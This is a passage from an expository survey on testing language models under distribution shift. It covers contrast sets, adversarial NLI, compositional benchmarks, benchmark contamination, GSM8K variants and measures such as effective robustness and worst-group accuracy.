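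*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) had used crowd workers, who are cheaper than experts, to make similar edits. Each worker rewrote a film review to reverse its verdict without making unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Other workers edited the premises and hypotheses of SNLI. BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 90.4% on the original pairs but 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise.

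The edits introduce patterns that a model can learn. A small network trained on original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals and 55.7% on edited reviews. When trained on edited reviews, it scored 89.1% on other edited reviews and 62.5% on originals. Training on edited reviews made others like them easier to classify, probably because workers often made the same kinds of changes, such as altering the star rating or putting praise in ironic quotation marks. A network trained on both kinds did well on both. Edited data is therefore useful for training, but once a model has trained on it, testing on more edits by the same workers is effectively an i.i.d. test.

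A more basic limit, which Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, is that contrast sets can show only that a model has misunderstood something, not that it has understood, because nobody can write every possible edit. Each set also tests only the changes its author thought of.

### Questions written to fool a model

Designers can have people search for examples that a model gets wrong, rather than guess which ones will be difficult. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Yixin Nie and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage, mostly from Wikipedia, and one of the three NLI labels. The worker wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label, saw immediately how a model classified it, and tried again if the model was right. Other people then checked the items that had fooled the model. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new items, and had workers try to fool that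 one.

In one item, the passage says that a Mexican journalist worked for several newspapers before his assassination. The hypothesis says that another individual "laid waste to" him. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral", presumably because "laid waste to" is an odd phrase to use about a person.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests for BOSS, T5-large fine-tuned on MNLI scored 89.4% on MNLI but 36.2% on ANLI, where guessing would get about 33%. Two GPT-3.5 models scored between 47% and 51% on ANLI, and Google's PaLM 2, from the same year, scored between 63% and 73% depending on the round. ANLI also seems to offer current models fewer shortcuts than MNLI does, judging by the noun-deletion test described earlier.

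Dynabench, a public platform for the procedure, opened in 2020. People could try to fool the current best model on each of several tasks, and a better model would then replace it as the target. Some of the DynaSent sentences in BOSS come from Dynabench.

The usual objection, which Bowman and Dahl made against adversarial tests in general, is that such a test measures the weaknesses of whichever model the writers were attacking. ANLI's own results show the effect. The writers attacked BERT in the first round and a version of the stronger model RoBERTa in the second. With both models fine-tuned on just SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues got these scores:

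| Model | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 29% |
| RoBERTa | 48% | 25% |

BERT scores zero by design, because the test contains only items that it got wrong. In the second round, BERT, the weaker model, scores slightly higher than RoBERTa. Neither column measures how much better RoBERTa is at inference.

The distortion can be extreme when a program generates the adversarial examples. Yuan and colleagues built one test set by automatically altering online comments until a toxicity classifier misclassified them. T0-3B, prompted without examples, correctly classified 11% of ordinary comments and 81% of the altered ones. The most likely explanation is that it labeled nearly everything toxic and that most of the altered comments were toxic. Among the fine-tuned T5 models, those that did better on ordinary comments did worse on the altered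 ones.

For this reason, Gardner and colleagues did not use models when writing contrast sets, though they thought it acceptable to try a few edits on a model first to see which phenomena were worth the effort. The adversarial method is still better for seeking out unsuspected faults, as long as people read the results as a list of faults and not as an error rate.

### New combinations of familiar parts

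Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns the verb "jump" can carry out "jump twice" straight away. Lake and Baroni (2018) used SCAN to test whether networks could do the same. SCAN is a small artificial language of about 20,000 commands, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. In one split, "jump" appeared in the training set only on its own, while other verbs appeared in every sort of combination. The test set consisted of longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice", for which the correct output is JUMP JUMP.

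Networks that they trained from scratch got over 99% right when the split was random. On the "jump" split the best got about 1%.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, does something similar with simple English. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical formula. A word such as "hedgehog" might occur only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. The networks scored 96% to 99% on an ordinary test set and 16% to 35% on the new combinations.

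This design gives the cleanest evidence, since the designer generates all the data and knows exactly what the training set leaves out. Pretrained models largely remove that advantage. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into parts, and it solved at least 99% of every SCAN split. This shows that the model can follow a method, but not whether it can use a word in combinations it has never seen, because it had seen "jump twice", or something very close, many times in pretraining. Hupkes and colleagues note that tests of large models on invented or rare words face the same problem, because without the training data researchers can't tell whether a word is new.

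It's also unclear how far results on such languages carry over to ordinary ones. Hupkes and colleagues found little evidence that models that combine parts well on these tests do better at practical tasks, although practical usefulness was the most common reason researchers gave for running the tests.

### Families of easy questions

The designs above mostly test whether a model can still solve a task when something changes. A strong model can usually solve an easy task in any version, so its users care whether it does so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of this reliability, built for Google DeepMind.

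The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each containing four close variants of one elementary task. In one prompt, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them (there are four). In another, it is to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

The results depend on two ways of counting repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If a model is right with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

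pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that is right half the time has a 94% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right (pass@4) and a 6% chance of getting all four right (pass^4). Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick out the right answer afterwards, such as writing a proof that a program can check, while pass^k suits work that nobody will check.

Under the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. If attempts are independent, even a model that is right 98% of the time passes a family with a probability of only 0.98^16, or about 72%.

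Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right and solved every family at least once. Under the strict measure, they passed 85.8% of families on average, and the best passed 92.4%. Smaller, faster models did far worse. One passed only 18.6%, although it solved nearly every family at least once.

These figures also show that the errors aren't independent. If they were, a model with 98% accuracy would be unlikely to pass much more than 72% of the families. The top models passed more because their errors were concentrated in a few families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

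The test's main weakness is how its designers selected tasks. They included a family of prompts only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed the first prompt at least once in four attempts, and if the task was of a kind where failure looks absurd. The test is therefore partly adversarial, and its scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Later models have an advantage over the five used for selection, but it is probably smaller than in ANLI because only one of the five had to fail.

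Nor does the exam establish a distribution shift in the strict sense. The prompts are newly written, which rules out memorised answers, but questions about counting objects in a picture are surely common in training data. A model that solves three variants and fails the fourth is unreliable whether or not the fourth is out-of-distribution. (Altered versions of public benchmarks also keep the task fixed, but designers use them mainly to detect memorisation.)

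### Bad labels, hard items and doubtful shifts

A low score on any of these tests can have causes other than a lack of robustness.

Selecting difficult items increases the share of wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions are mislabeled, and a model gives the true answer to 90% of both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled questions. It will disagree with the label on 98 of the 980 correctly labeled questions and 18 of the 20 mislabeled ones. If a designer keeps only these 116 questions, the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 16%. This is why ANLI needed other people to check each item that fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues had three workers vote on every edited SNLI pair and discarded about 9% of the data.

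Strict scoring also magnifies the effect of wrong labels. If 1% of the prompts in a test like Humanity's First Exam had wrong labels, about 4% of its families of four prompts would contain at least one, and a model that answered every prompt correctly would fail all of those families.

Human scores on the shifted items help to show whether the test is fair. For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues gave annotators brief instructions and a few examples from the original datasets, then 1,000 items from each new dataset. The annotators averaged 80.1%, only 5.5 points above ELECTRA-large's 74.6%. ELECTRA-large's own score fell by 14.6 points between the original and new datasets, so the smaller gap with humans suggests that a good part of this drop came from harder items or doubtful labels.

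Human performance isn't always a suitable baseline, however, and Koh and colleagues propose another comparison. Researchers commonly compare a model's score on familiar data with its score on unfamiliar data, but the gap can reflect a difference in difficulty as well as the shift. It's better to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. If a model also trained on some data from the new distribution does much better on the same test, then the items were solvable and the shift was the obstacle. Koh and colleagues could do this for only some of their datasets, because it requires a lot of labelled data from the new distribution.

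Shen and colleagues report a comparison of this kind for text. Their detector classified academic writing as human, machine-made or mixed, with an accuracy of 93.7% on familiar subjects and 72.7% on an unfamiliar one. After some further fine-tuning on texts from the unfamiliar subject, its accuracy there rose to 91.5%, so nearly all of the drop was due to the shift.

It is hardest to show that the test and training distributions differ at all when models are pretrained on the web. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, offers three kinds of evidence. It reports that its items hardly overlap with the training data of open models, that statistical comparisons match its items with the unusual part of that data, and that both open and closed models do worse on its items than on ordinary ones.

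The third kind is weak on its own, because models do worse on any harder set. It's even weaker here, because Lin and colleagues selected objects that other image-and-text models matched poorly with their descriptions, such as something in the background of a photograph. The overlap check is more direct, but nobody outside the companies can run it on a closed model. Yuan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the only shift anyone could confirm for such models was one in time, by using texts that appeared after the pretraining data was collected.

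## What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web?

Researchers often have to assume that a test is out-of-distribution because the model's pretraining data is secret. Even public data can be too large to search easily. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether the pretraining data of two model families included HANS, ANLI and other NLI test sets. The data of one family, OLMo 2, is public, but they found it harder to search than they expected because most search methods need an enormous index.

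A model's high score on a test may reflect contamination, meaning that the training data included the test items or close copies of them.

### Copies, paraphrases and familiar tasks

An exact copy repeats a test item word for word. A paraphrase, or "semantic duplicate", poses the same problem in different words, so a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. A model can also be familiar with a type of task because it trained on many similar problems, even if none of them reveals the answer to the test item.

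Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's public training data for copies and paraphrases of benchmark problems. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one paraphrase for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming contest problems. One of the later datasets also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error Olmo's developers have since corrected.

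The MBPP figure is less worrying than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate is another program that does the same. It would be hard to teach a model Python without any programs like these.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88%, and it rose just as much on the other half of the puzzles. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR items made almost no difference.

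They then tried a more realistic amount, mixing four paraphrases of each puzzle in one half of MuSR into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three small models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the paraphrases. But the four paraphrases of each of the 125 puzzles made up 5% of the mixture, which is a lot of practice at one kind of puzzle.

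Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", because the gains extended to other items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence that gains mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks is thin. The benchmark they compared with MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored close to chance with or without the extra training. Training on paraphrases of MBPP raised the score on another programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning.

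### Looking for traces

Developers who have the training data usually search it for strings that also appear in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method catches exact copies but few paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to the duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

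Outsiders can look at the probability a model assigns to the test text, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on. But they also assign high probability to simple, conventional text that is new to them. The probabilities therefore need to be compared with those for texts from the same distribution that the model definitely didn't train on, and for a public benchmark such texts often aren't available.

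Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods of detecting training data on 25 models and got the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases. One method, CoDeC, puts another item from the same dataset in the prompt and checks whether this makes the test item more predictable. If it doesn't, CoDeC flags the dataset as probable training data. On samples from four parts of a pretraining corpus, CoDeC flagged all the text that the models had trained on, but also all the text that their developers had held back, so it detected a familiar kind of text rather than the specific texts used in training.

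A third check is to give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A match on a long, distinctive item is strong evidence of memorisation, but the lack of a match proves little because a model can benefit from text it can't recite. Boglioni and colleagues tried this check and a probability test. Most of their results were inconclusive, though they saw no sign that the models had memorised whole test sets.

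Reasoning models are even harder to check for contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training an advanced reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked solutions left hardly any evidence that existing detectors could pick up. A clean result can also become outdated, because the next web crawl may include the benchmark, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

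### New questions for an old test

A more direct approach is to write new questions that closely match an old test and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular public set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators wrote new problems without help from a language model. After several rounds of checks, the researchers kept 1,205 problems whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K, and called the set GSM1k.

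Several checks indicated that GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

The largest drops were about 8 points from GSM8K to GSM1k. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the GSM8K text, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

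For any single model, a small gap means little. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both tests, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.16 / 1,205 + 0.16 / 1,319) ≈ 1.6 points

where 1,319 is the number of GSM8K test problems. A gap of up to about 3 points could easily be chance. The pattern across whole families of models is better evidence.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have done so well either because their developers filtered the training data better or because the models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Contaminated models could still do more than recite. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved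 more than half of the new problems.

### Changing the names and numbers

Generating problems from templates is quicker than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored higher on the originals than they typically did on the variants. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

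They also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But each version has only 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. So the spread shows only that the model sometimes makes mistakes, which was already clear from its average score.

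Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. After accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

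A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there was no drop, and with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is easy to miss. The models all answered the same questions, so larger numbers could have hurt them all at once, which may explain why so many got worse rather than better.

### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, adding an irrelevant remark to math problems lowered every model's accuracy, in one case by more than 65 points. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

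*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, describes a rerun from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, hadn't released the problems with irrelevant remarks, so Opus wrote new remarks for 945 problems. On these problems, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected remark said that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 problems that passed, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the range of chance.

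The loss also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous questions probably caused much of the original drop. We can't tell how much, because the original problems aren't public and a strict filter may also have kept the easiest remarks. The kiwi problem itself seems clear, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

### New numbers, chosen automatically

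Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the change of numbers and avoided large ones. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes the calculation as a formula, 48 + 48/2, and a program checks that it gives the known answer.
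2. The model proposes new values that suit the story, such as 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May.
3. The program computes the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.
4. The model lists the phrases to change, and the program makes the changes and checks the result.

Researchers tested three models on altered versions of problems that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had solved. MAWPS is a set of shorter, simpler problems.

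| Model | GSM8K, all originals | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, all originals | MAWPS, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

Barker and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 12 to 26 points on altered GSM8K problems. They measure these drops from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every original, but the other two models had not. Gemma 4 had solved at most 86% of those originals, so if the altered problems are typical of them, its accuracy fell by at most 12 points rather than the reported 26. DeepSeek-R1's fell by at most 7 points rather than 19. Measuring from 100% also gives small drops on MAWPS, even though all three models scored higher with the new numbers than on the full original set.

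Some of the GSM8K drop is probably real, since all three models did worse on the altered problems than on the full set, even though the altered ones came from problems that GPT-OSS could solve. Errors in the altered problems are another possible cause. Only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed the automatic checks, compared with 94% for MAWPS, and people didn't check all of those that passed.

### Dated and private questions

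Test builders can also use questions written after a model's training data was collected. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training cut-off. Some DeepSeek models did markedly worse on problems published after their cut-offs. LiveBench, also from 2024, regularly adds questions based on recent material such as maths competitions and news articles, and uses only questions with objectively correct answers.

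A sudden fall in a model's score at its training cut-off is good evidence of contamination, because there's no other reason for contest problems to become harder on that date. A score on recent problems alone is less informative, because a new problem may need the same trick as many old ones. Its date rules out copies in the training data, but not similar problems. The benchmark's builders also have to keep adding questions, because each new model has a later cut-off.

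Private tests stay useful for longer. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, promising to release it by June 2025 or once three open models from different families reached 95%. But to test a commercial model, they had to send the questions to its developer's servers. They believed that developers usually don't train on such questions, but held back a few extra problems in case any did. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes or ambiguity, a drawback that the dispute over irrelevant remarks illustrates.

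### Base 9 and improbable answers

A model may answer new questions of a familiar kind but fail when the rules change. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by altering the rules of familiar tasks. In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62, because you carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 got nearly all two-digit sums right in base 10 but far fewer in base 9. It also did worse on other altered tasks, such as programming in a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0.

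People would also find base 9 harder, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-4 had only memorised sums. Wu and colleagues therefore added simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model had understood the new rule. These checks make misunderstanding a less likely explanation, but the two tasks still differ in difficulty.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by keeping the rule the same and changing how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable, though the steps are identical. The researchers argue that a network trained to predict text still tends to produce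 probable text when the task requires something else.

In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It got 92% of the most probable messages right and 47% of the least probable. Training for reasoning had raised both scores a lot but did not remove the gap. These models are far weaker than today's, so the measured size of the effect is out of date.

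### Does "out-of-distribution" still mean anything?

One view is that "out-of-distribution" has lost its meaning for models trained on the web. Lin and colleagues, who built OODBench, write that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data has become ill-defined. The older method of testing a model on categories missing from its training set can't work if nobody can list the categories in that set. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more practical version of this view, that developers can train models on all common tasks, so generalising beyond the training data matters less. They accept this as a valid aim but want developers to say so when they pursue it.

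In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) would keep the term and, like Hupkes and colleagues, tie it to a particular training stage. They also distinguish whether the data from that stage is available in full, in part or not at all. For instance, a model that fails on a coding request in an odd format may know the programming language from pretraining but never have seen the format in instruction training. That problem needs a different remedy from missing knowledge. This describes a failure more clearly, but it still doesn't let anyone check an input against secret data.

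The other response is to measure distance from known training data instead of using a yes-or-no label. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) did this for models that write programs. Among problems outside the training distribution, the ones the models solved were, on average, closer to the nearest training example than the ones they failed.

Distance from the training data works less well as a measure for general text. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, compared benchmarks with two public pretraining corpora. When they translated one task into several languages, the model did best in English, the language closest to its training data. But across different tasks, none of their similarity measures reliably predicted accuracy, and the measures didn't agree with one another. For example, a model could tell whether a forum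 post was about bicycles or computer science but not whether it was posted before or after noon, though the posts in both tasks were equally similar to the training data.

Yauney and colleagues caution that their models were small and that all the benchmarks may have been close to the training data. *LMD3* (2024) argues that, with the right measure, the density of training data around a question can explain a good deal of a model's performance.

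A deeper objection is that a question can be far from the training data and still have an answer that follows from that data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives the example of a repeating mathematical pattern. Anyone who knows that the pattern repeats can use the training data to answer more than half of the distant test questions. These questions were on average further from the training data than the unanswerable ones (1.16 compared with 0.82), so a system that refused the most distant questions would tend to refuse those it could have answered by knowing the pattern.

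Distance is therefore worth measuring when the training data is open and researchers have a measure that suits the task, as with short programs. It can't yet replace the general idea of a distribution shift, and nobody can compute it for a closed model. Researchers can still test a closed model by changing one thing about a test, such as its date or its numbers, checking with people that the new version is no harder, and reporting the difference in score without claiming that either version is new to the model.

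## How is robustness separated from general accuracy?

A raw OOD score mixes robustness with general accuracy. Suppose model 1 scores 85% on ID items and 74% on OOD items, while model 2 scores 92% and 76%. Model 2 has the higher OOD score, but it is also more accurate in general.

The drop from ID to OOD accuracy, which is 11 points for model 1 and 16 for model 2, also depends on general accuracy. A classifier that guesses between two equally common labels gets 50% on both tests, so it has no drop. Among models that have learned something, the more accurate ones often have smaller drops because they make fewer mistakes on both tests.

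### Effective robustness

The usual solution is to compare a model's OOD score with those of other models that have the same ID score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that a fitted line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. Researchers fit the line to many ordinary models, trained without any special method for robustness. They usually do this on a logit scale:

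logit β(x) = w × logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. The scale also keeps the predictions between 0% and 100%.

Suppose model 1 has 85% ID accuracy and 74% OOD accuracy, and model 2 has 92% and 76%. If the line predicts OOD accuracies of 70% for model 1 and 79% for model 2, their effective robustness is 74 − 70 = +4 points and 76 − 79 = −3 points. Model 2 therefore has lower effective robustness despite its higher OOD accuracy.

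Of these two, model 2 is still the better choice for OOD data because it is right more often. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method helps with the shift itself. It isn't enough alone, though, because a method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both tests. Taori and colleagues found this with image classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to their input. On video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ones built on a common network called ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same network with ordinary training. They therefore also report this difference in accuracy under the shift, which they call relative robustness.

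An effective robustness of zero means only that a model is typical. If every model used to fit the line does badly under a shift, a new model that does just as badly scores zero.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

The measure depends on ID scores predicting OOD scores well. The main evidence for this in language comes from *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020). They built four new test sets for SQuAD, one from more Wikipedia articles, like the original, and the others from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Crowd workers got nearly the same instructions as for the original, so little changed except the source of the passages.

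The team ran over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. F1 scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on the *Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Yet a straight line through the models' scores accounted for 97%, 90% and 89% of the variation between them on these three sets. The fit for Amazon rose to 94% on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale.

| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Drop |
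|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

The table shows why the drop is a misleading measure of robustness. On a logit scale, the first four models lie almost exactly on one line, although their drops range from 21.0 points to 9.2. XLNet has a smaller drop than BiDAF with ELMo but falls 4 to 5 points below that line. XLNet-123, a variant with nearly the same SQuAD score, does not have this shortfall.

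The people in the last row were members of the research team, who had practised on 500 questions. Their score was also 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions, so the switch to product reviews barely lowered their score. This shows that most of the Amazon questions were answerable and that the models' drop wasn't inevitable.

Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. The best of these scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others stayed close to it.

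### Why is there a line, and when does it break?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models for the same pattern on image tasks. The line relating in-distribution to OOD accuracy accounted for over 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy on new versions of two standard benchmarks, and 98% on satellite photographs from later years. Models trained on random subsets of the data, from 1% to 80%, had lower accuracy on both tests but stayed on the line. More data of the same kind therefore raised both accuracies without adding effective robustness.

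One possible explanation comes from a simple mathematical model in which each class is a cloud of points, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. If that direction is unrelated to what the classifiers learned, the shift affects them all similarly, and their accuracies before and after the shift fall close to a line. Someone who chooses the direction after studying the classifiers can break this pattern.

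Effective robustness is also hard to interpret on adversarial test sets. Taori and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while scores rose steeply for the more accurate ones, so the line relating ImageNet-A scores to standard accuracy bent sharply. The same caution applies to ANLI.

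The line can also fail on natural data. In the 2021 study, Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where models with higher ID scores did worse on OOD data. In such cases, researchers who select models by ID score would discard the most robust ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the trend.

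### A good average can hide a reversed trend

Even when average scores fall along a line, the more accurate models can also do worse on some groups of items. Suppose model P has 90% ID accuracy and model Q has 80%. P gets 95% on the first half of the OOD test and 60% on the second, while Q gets 75% and 70%. P averages 77.5% and Q 72.5%, so the model with the higher ID score also has the higher OOD score, as the line predicts, even though P scores 10 points lower than Q on the second half.

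Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard OOD tests. For one of these, the WILDS toxicity test, they trained 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2. Across all 52,823 OOD comments, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.98. When an algorithm selected 25,000 of those comments to make the correlation as low as possible, it fell to −0.96.

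An algorithm with that much freedom might exploit chance, so they chose the comments using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. They also tried 25,000 random comments and the 25,000 that models most often got wrong, and the correlation was 0.98 in both cases. A smaller or harder sample alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal. A few extreme models may exaggerate its strength, since the correlation between the models' *ranks* was −0.73.

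It is less clear what the selected items have in common. For chest X-rays, where patient records were available, 68% of the images in a selected group had a label for certain conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% of all images. The difference is real, but the label describes the group poorly because it is nearly as common among all images. The result is good evidence that a high correlation doesn't rule out shortcuts, but it gives a developer little idea of which users a model will fail.

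### Worst-group accuracy

Where researchers can name the groups in advance, they can report accuracy on the worst of them instead of the average:

worst-group accuracy = the lowest value of accuracy(g) over all groups g

WILDS scores its toxicity classifier this way. The measure is useful for finding shortcuts that work for most items. A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), an ordinary classifier got 57.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. Kumar raised this to 80.8% by giving more weight to training pictures whose predictions flipped easily under a small change. With the true group labels, the figure was 85.8%.

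Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. If a model is 80% accurate on each of 16 groups and the test has 100 items per group, the lowest of the 16 scores will average about 73% by chance alone. Small groups can also mislead developers who use them to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case with only two minority examples, where a long search through training settings may turn up a model that gets both right by luck.

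Worst-group accuracy does not by itself separate robustness from general accuracy. The 98% fit that *Accuracy on the Line* reports for satellite photographs was for accuracy on the worst-performing region of the world, so models that were better overall were also better there. Researchers can still fit a line to worst-group scores and see which models lie above it.

### Does a result on one OOD test carry over to another?

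Many papers measure robustness with a single OOD test. That would be reasonable if a model that did better than expected on one such test usually did so on others. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether this holds for two families of open models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (7 to 32 billion).

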